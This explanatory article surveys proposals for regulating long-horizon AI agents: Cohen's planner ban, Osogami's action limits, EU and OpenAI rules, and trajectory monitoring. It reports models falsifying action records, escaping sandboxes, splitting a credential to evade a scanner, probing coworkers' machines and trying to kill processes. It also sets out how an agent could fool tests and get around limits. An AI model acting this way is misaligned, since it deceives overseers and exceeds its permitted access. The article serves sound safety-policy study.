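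Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy gave the definition of a long-term planning agent in a September 2024 interview with Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition concerns how far ahead an agent looks and the period over which it optimises, so an agent can meet it however briefly it runs. Cohen's main example is a reinforcement-learning agent with a long horizon.

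Cohen and colleagues start from the incentive that Cohen had described in 2022, for a reward-maximising agent to take control of its own reward. The 2024 paper extends this to long-term planners in general and adds that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable ones. Cohen explained why in the interview:

1. Testers can't safely give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, because it might succeed.
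2. They have to give it a fake opportunity instead, such as a simulated one.
3. An agent that recognises the fake can work out that people will deploy it only if it passes.
4. It therefore behaves well in the test, whatever it would do with a real opportunity.

Cohen said that even if hundreds of papers showed such tests working on the most advanced agents of the day, they would be irrelevant to the first agent that realizes the test is a trick.

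The incidents of 2026 support only part of this argument. Models in tests did consider whether their surroundings were real, as the argument requires. But Mythos 5 caused harm because it mistook the real internet for a simulation, whereas Cohen's agent behaves well because it correctly identifies a test. Tests also revealed plenty of bad behaviour in these models. These findings don't refute the argument, which is about agents that recognise tests reliably and want to pass them, but the behaviour of current models doesn't yet give it much support.

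Cohen and colleagues propose prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. To help prevent unlawful development, they also propose "mandatory reporting and production controls" in their abstract.

Cohen suggested deciding which agents are too capable by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computing power and type of training that could produce them. A regulator could exempt any system trained with less computing power. Cohen called this measure crude and did not settle on a threshold, suggesting 10 to the power of "20 something" operations or perhaps "30 something". He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects even a very good imitator to act no more capably than the people it copies.

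Cohen accepted that the ban would cover some harmless systems. He thought research could narrow it but saw no way to draw a tight boundary in advance, and argued that governments couldn't safely wait for one. They could relax the rules once researchers knew how to make such planners safe. For other countries, he suggested treaties with verification, or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware. If a ban was politically impossible for now, export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests might still help.

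### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

A year later, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposed regulating how an agent runs instead of how developers build it. Osogami argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that training computation is a poor guide to the risk from agents that do much of their reasoning while they work.

Counting the computation used during that work has its own problems. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a dangerous loophole. An agent can also store the results of its reasoning. For example, after a long search for a good sequence of steps, it could train itself to produce the whole sequence at once, so the next run would need very little computation.

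Osogami would set the limit by counting actions. Designers can remove actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so he treats each remaining action as harmless on its own in normal circumstances and long combinations of actions as the source of danger. His simplest rule is that an agent may take T actions in a row without consulting a person once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. At the limit, the agent has to consult someone, and it can then continue under careful supervision.

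Under this scheme, a developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent may take, how many it may take in a row, and how the developer counts them. The developer would also provide evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator wouldn't need to know the state of the world in which the agent acts. Osogami considers this the main advantage, because nobody can list in advance every situation that might lead to a catastrophe.

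Developers cannot easily show that a given limit is safe. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million of six, so developers can test only a sample at any useful length. If n sampled runs pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one run in a million ends in an accident, a developer would need about three million accident-free runs, and would have to start again for each higher limit.

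The rule also assumes that risk grows gradually. A hack that takes 40 actions can't succeed in a run of 39, however many such runs a developer tests. In MONA's camera experiments, hacking appeared only once the horizon was long enough to cover the hack. But if the limit rises one action at a time, the first successful 40-action hack would happen just before a person looks at the result, which is a good time to find it if the damage is reversible.

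The two proposals would treat some systems in opposite ways. Cohen and colleagues would forbid building a superhuman planner that takes ten actions before each check-in, but Osogami's rule could allow it. Cohen and colleagues would accept a system that imitates an office worker and runs unattended for a month, but Osogami's rule would require evidence from runs almost as long.

### Objections and replies

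Neither proposal includes a precise measure of planning horizon. The *Science* paper doesn't specify how long a "long" horizon is. The think tank CFG also called for governments to prohibit long-term planning agents until someone proves them safe, but it defined them as systems able to devise and carry out complex strategies, partly from opaque goals that they generate themselves. A program that plans a building's heating for the whole winter fits the *Science* paper's definition but probably not CFG's. The *Science* paper's capability threshold would exempt the heating program, so in practice the threshold would do more than the horizon to determine which systems are covered.

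Osogami faces a similar difficulty in counting actions. If an agent writes a script that sends 10,000 emails and then runs it, that could count as a couple of actions or more than 10,000. He suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignoring private reasoning. Developers would choose the definition and the regulator would review it. He expects developers to choose one that lets their agents do useful work, and welcomes this because it forces them to list what the agents may do. But wanting agents to do useful work also gives developers a reason to define large actions that use up little of the limit.

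A user can get around a ban on 1,000-action runs by dividing the work among ten agents that take 100 actions each. Osogami proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together. A central program can do this if it controls all the agents. Otherwise, the agents have to report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

OpenAI's July 2026 test shows that this gap is serious, because a limit on each agent would not have covered what the agents did together on the message board. Relying on agents to report their own actions also looks risky, since some of those agents falsified their records. Osogami lists reliable halting as another open problem and suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. A counter outside the agent would be harder for it to tamper with, but the sandbox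 failures of 2026 show that outside barriers can fail too.

Limits on how long an agent may plan or run can lose value, because long jobs are often the ones worth automating. OpenAI's model needed long runs for work like its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Osogami agrees that usefulness and risk tend to grow together. His scheme would slow the spread of autonomous agents, which he says is intentional.

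Cohen's design for an agent called boxed myopic AI would keep some of the value. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and optimises only for the reward it gets before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the run ends before the door opens. Whatever the person does afterwards with the agent's advice can't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to influence the outside world. This goes further than an ordinary run limit because the optimisation horizon ends along with the run. Cohen acknowledged that such an agent couldn't interact with the economy at high speed. Kraus replied that businesses would by default build agents without the constraint, which is an argument for imposing it by law.

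### Long horizons in current rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models mentions long-term planning but doesn't quantify it. Developers can voluntarily use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities that developers should treat as potential sources of large-scale risk, including "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and "capabilities to operate autonomously". A separate list includes the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as the example.

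These entries list what developers should consider when they look for risks. They don't set a number of planning steps or working hours at which a model needs extra safeguards. The AI Act instead presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the kind of measure that Osogami criticises.

Run length does affect testing under the code. Developers who sign it agree to run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they may define by time or by the computation the model uses while working. They also agree to give their evaluators enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs". This last provision may be the most useful, because short tests would have missed the incidents of 2026.

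OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to using task length as a criterion. It defines "Long-range Autonomy" as the "ability for a model to execute a long-horizon sequence of actions" sufficient to cause a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. But OpenAI made this a "Research Category", which it studies but doesn't yet measure against a threshold. Only its three "Tracked Categories" have thresholds that require safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The listed response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also reaches a high level in one of those three.

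A form of autonomy has since become a factor in OpenAI's decisions through the cybersecurity category. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold depends on what the model can break into, and would apply equally to an attack that took ten minutes or ten days. The framework may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting it by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

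### Monitoring the whole run

Developers can also allow long runs and interrupt them when the agent's behaviour looks wrong, rather than at set times. After its long-running model got past its sandbox, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety barrier. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue.

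OpenAI reads whole trajectories because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. A security scanner had kept the model from other systems' private solutions by detecting a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed it whole. A person approving each command separately could easily have missed the purpose too. OpenAI's monitor is meant to assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

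The credential case was also easy for such a monitor, because the model wrote openly that it was avoiding the scanner. An agent that disguised its purpose would be harder to catch.

When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only those OpenAI judged to be of low severity. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is limited because a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing again. Replaying known failures also doesn't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of failure.

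Some of the misses are less reassuring than the label suggests. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, started exploring its user's other machines, and then tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access.

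False alarms are the main drawback for users, and a longer run is more likely to have one. If a monitor checks a run 1,000 times and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks, about 63 percent of harmless runs will stop at least once. With 100 checks, the figure is about 10 percent. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

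Monitoring also takes computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans to expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. For long jobs, that may still cost less than paying a person to check every few actions.

A monitor is useful only if someone can stop the agent in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for each stage from training to release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

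Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions in a run of between 10 and 34 hours, or roughly one every 20 to 70 seconds. At that pace, a single agent would take one or two more actions in the 35 seconds it needs to stop after being told to, and 700 agents would take several hundred or more in total. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the instruction, and in July OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the attack had ended.
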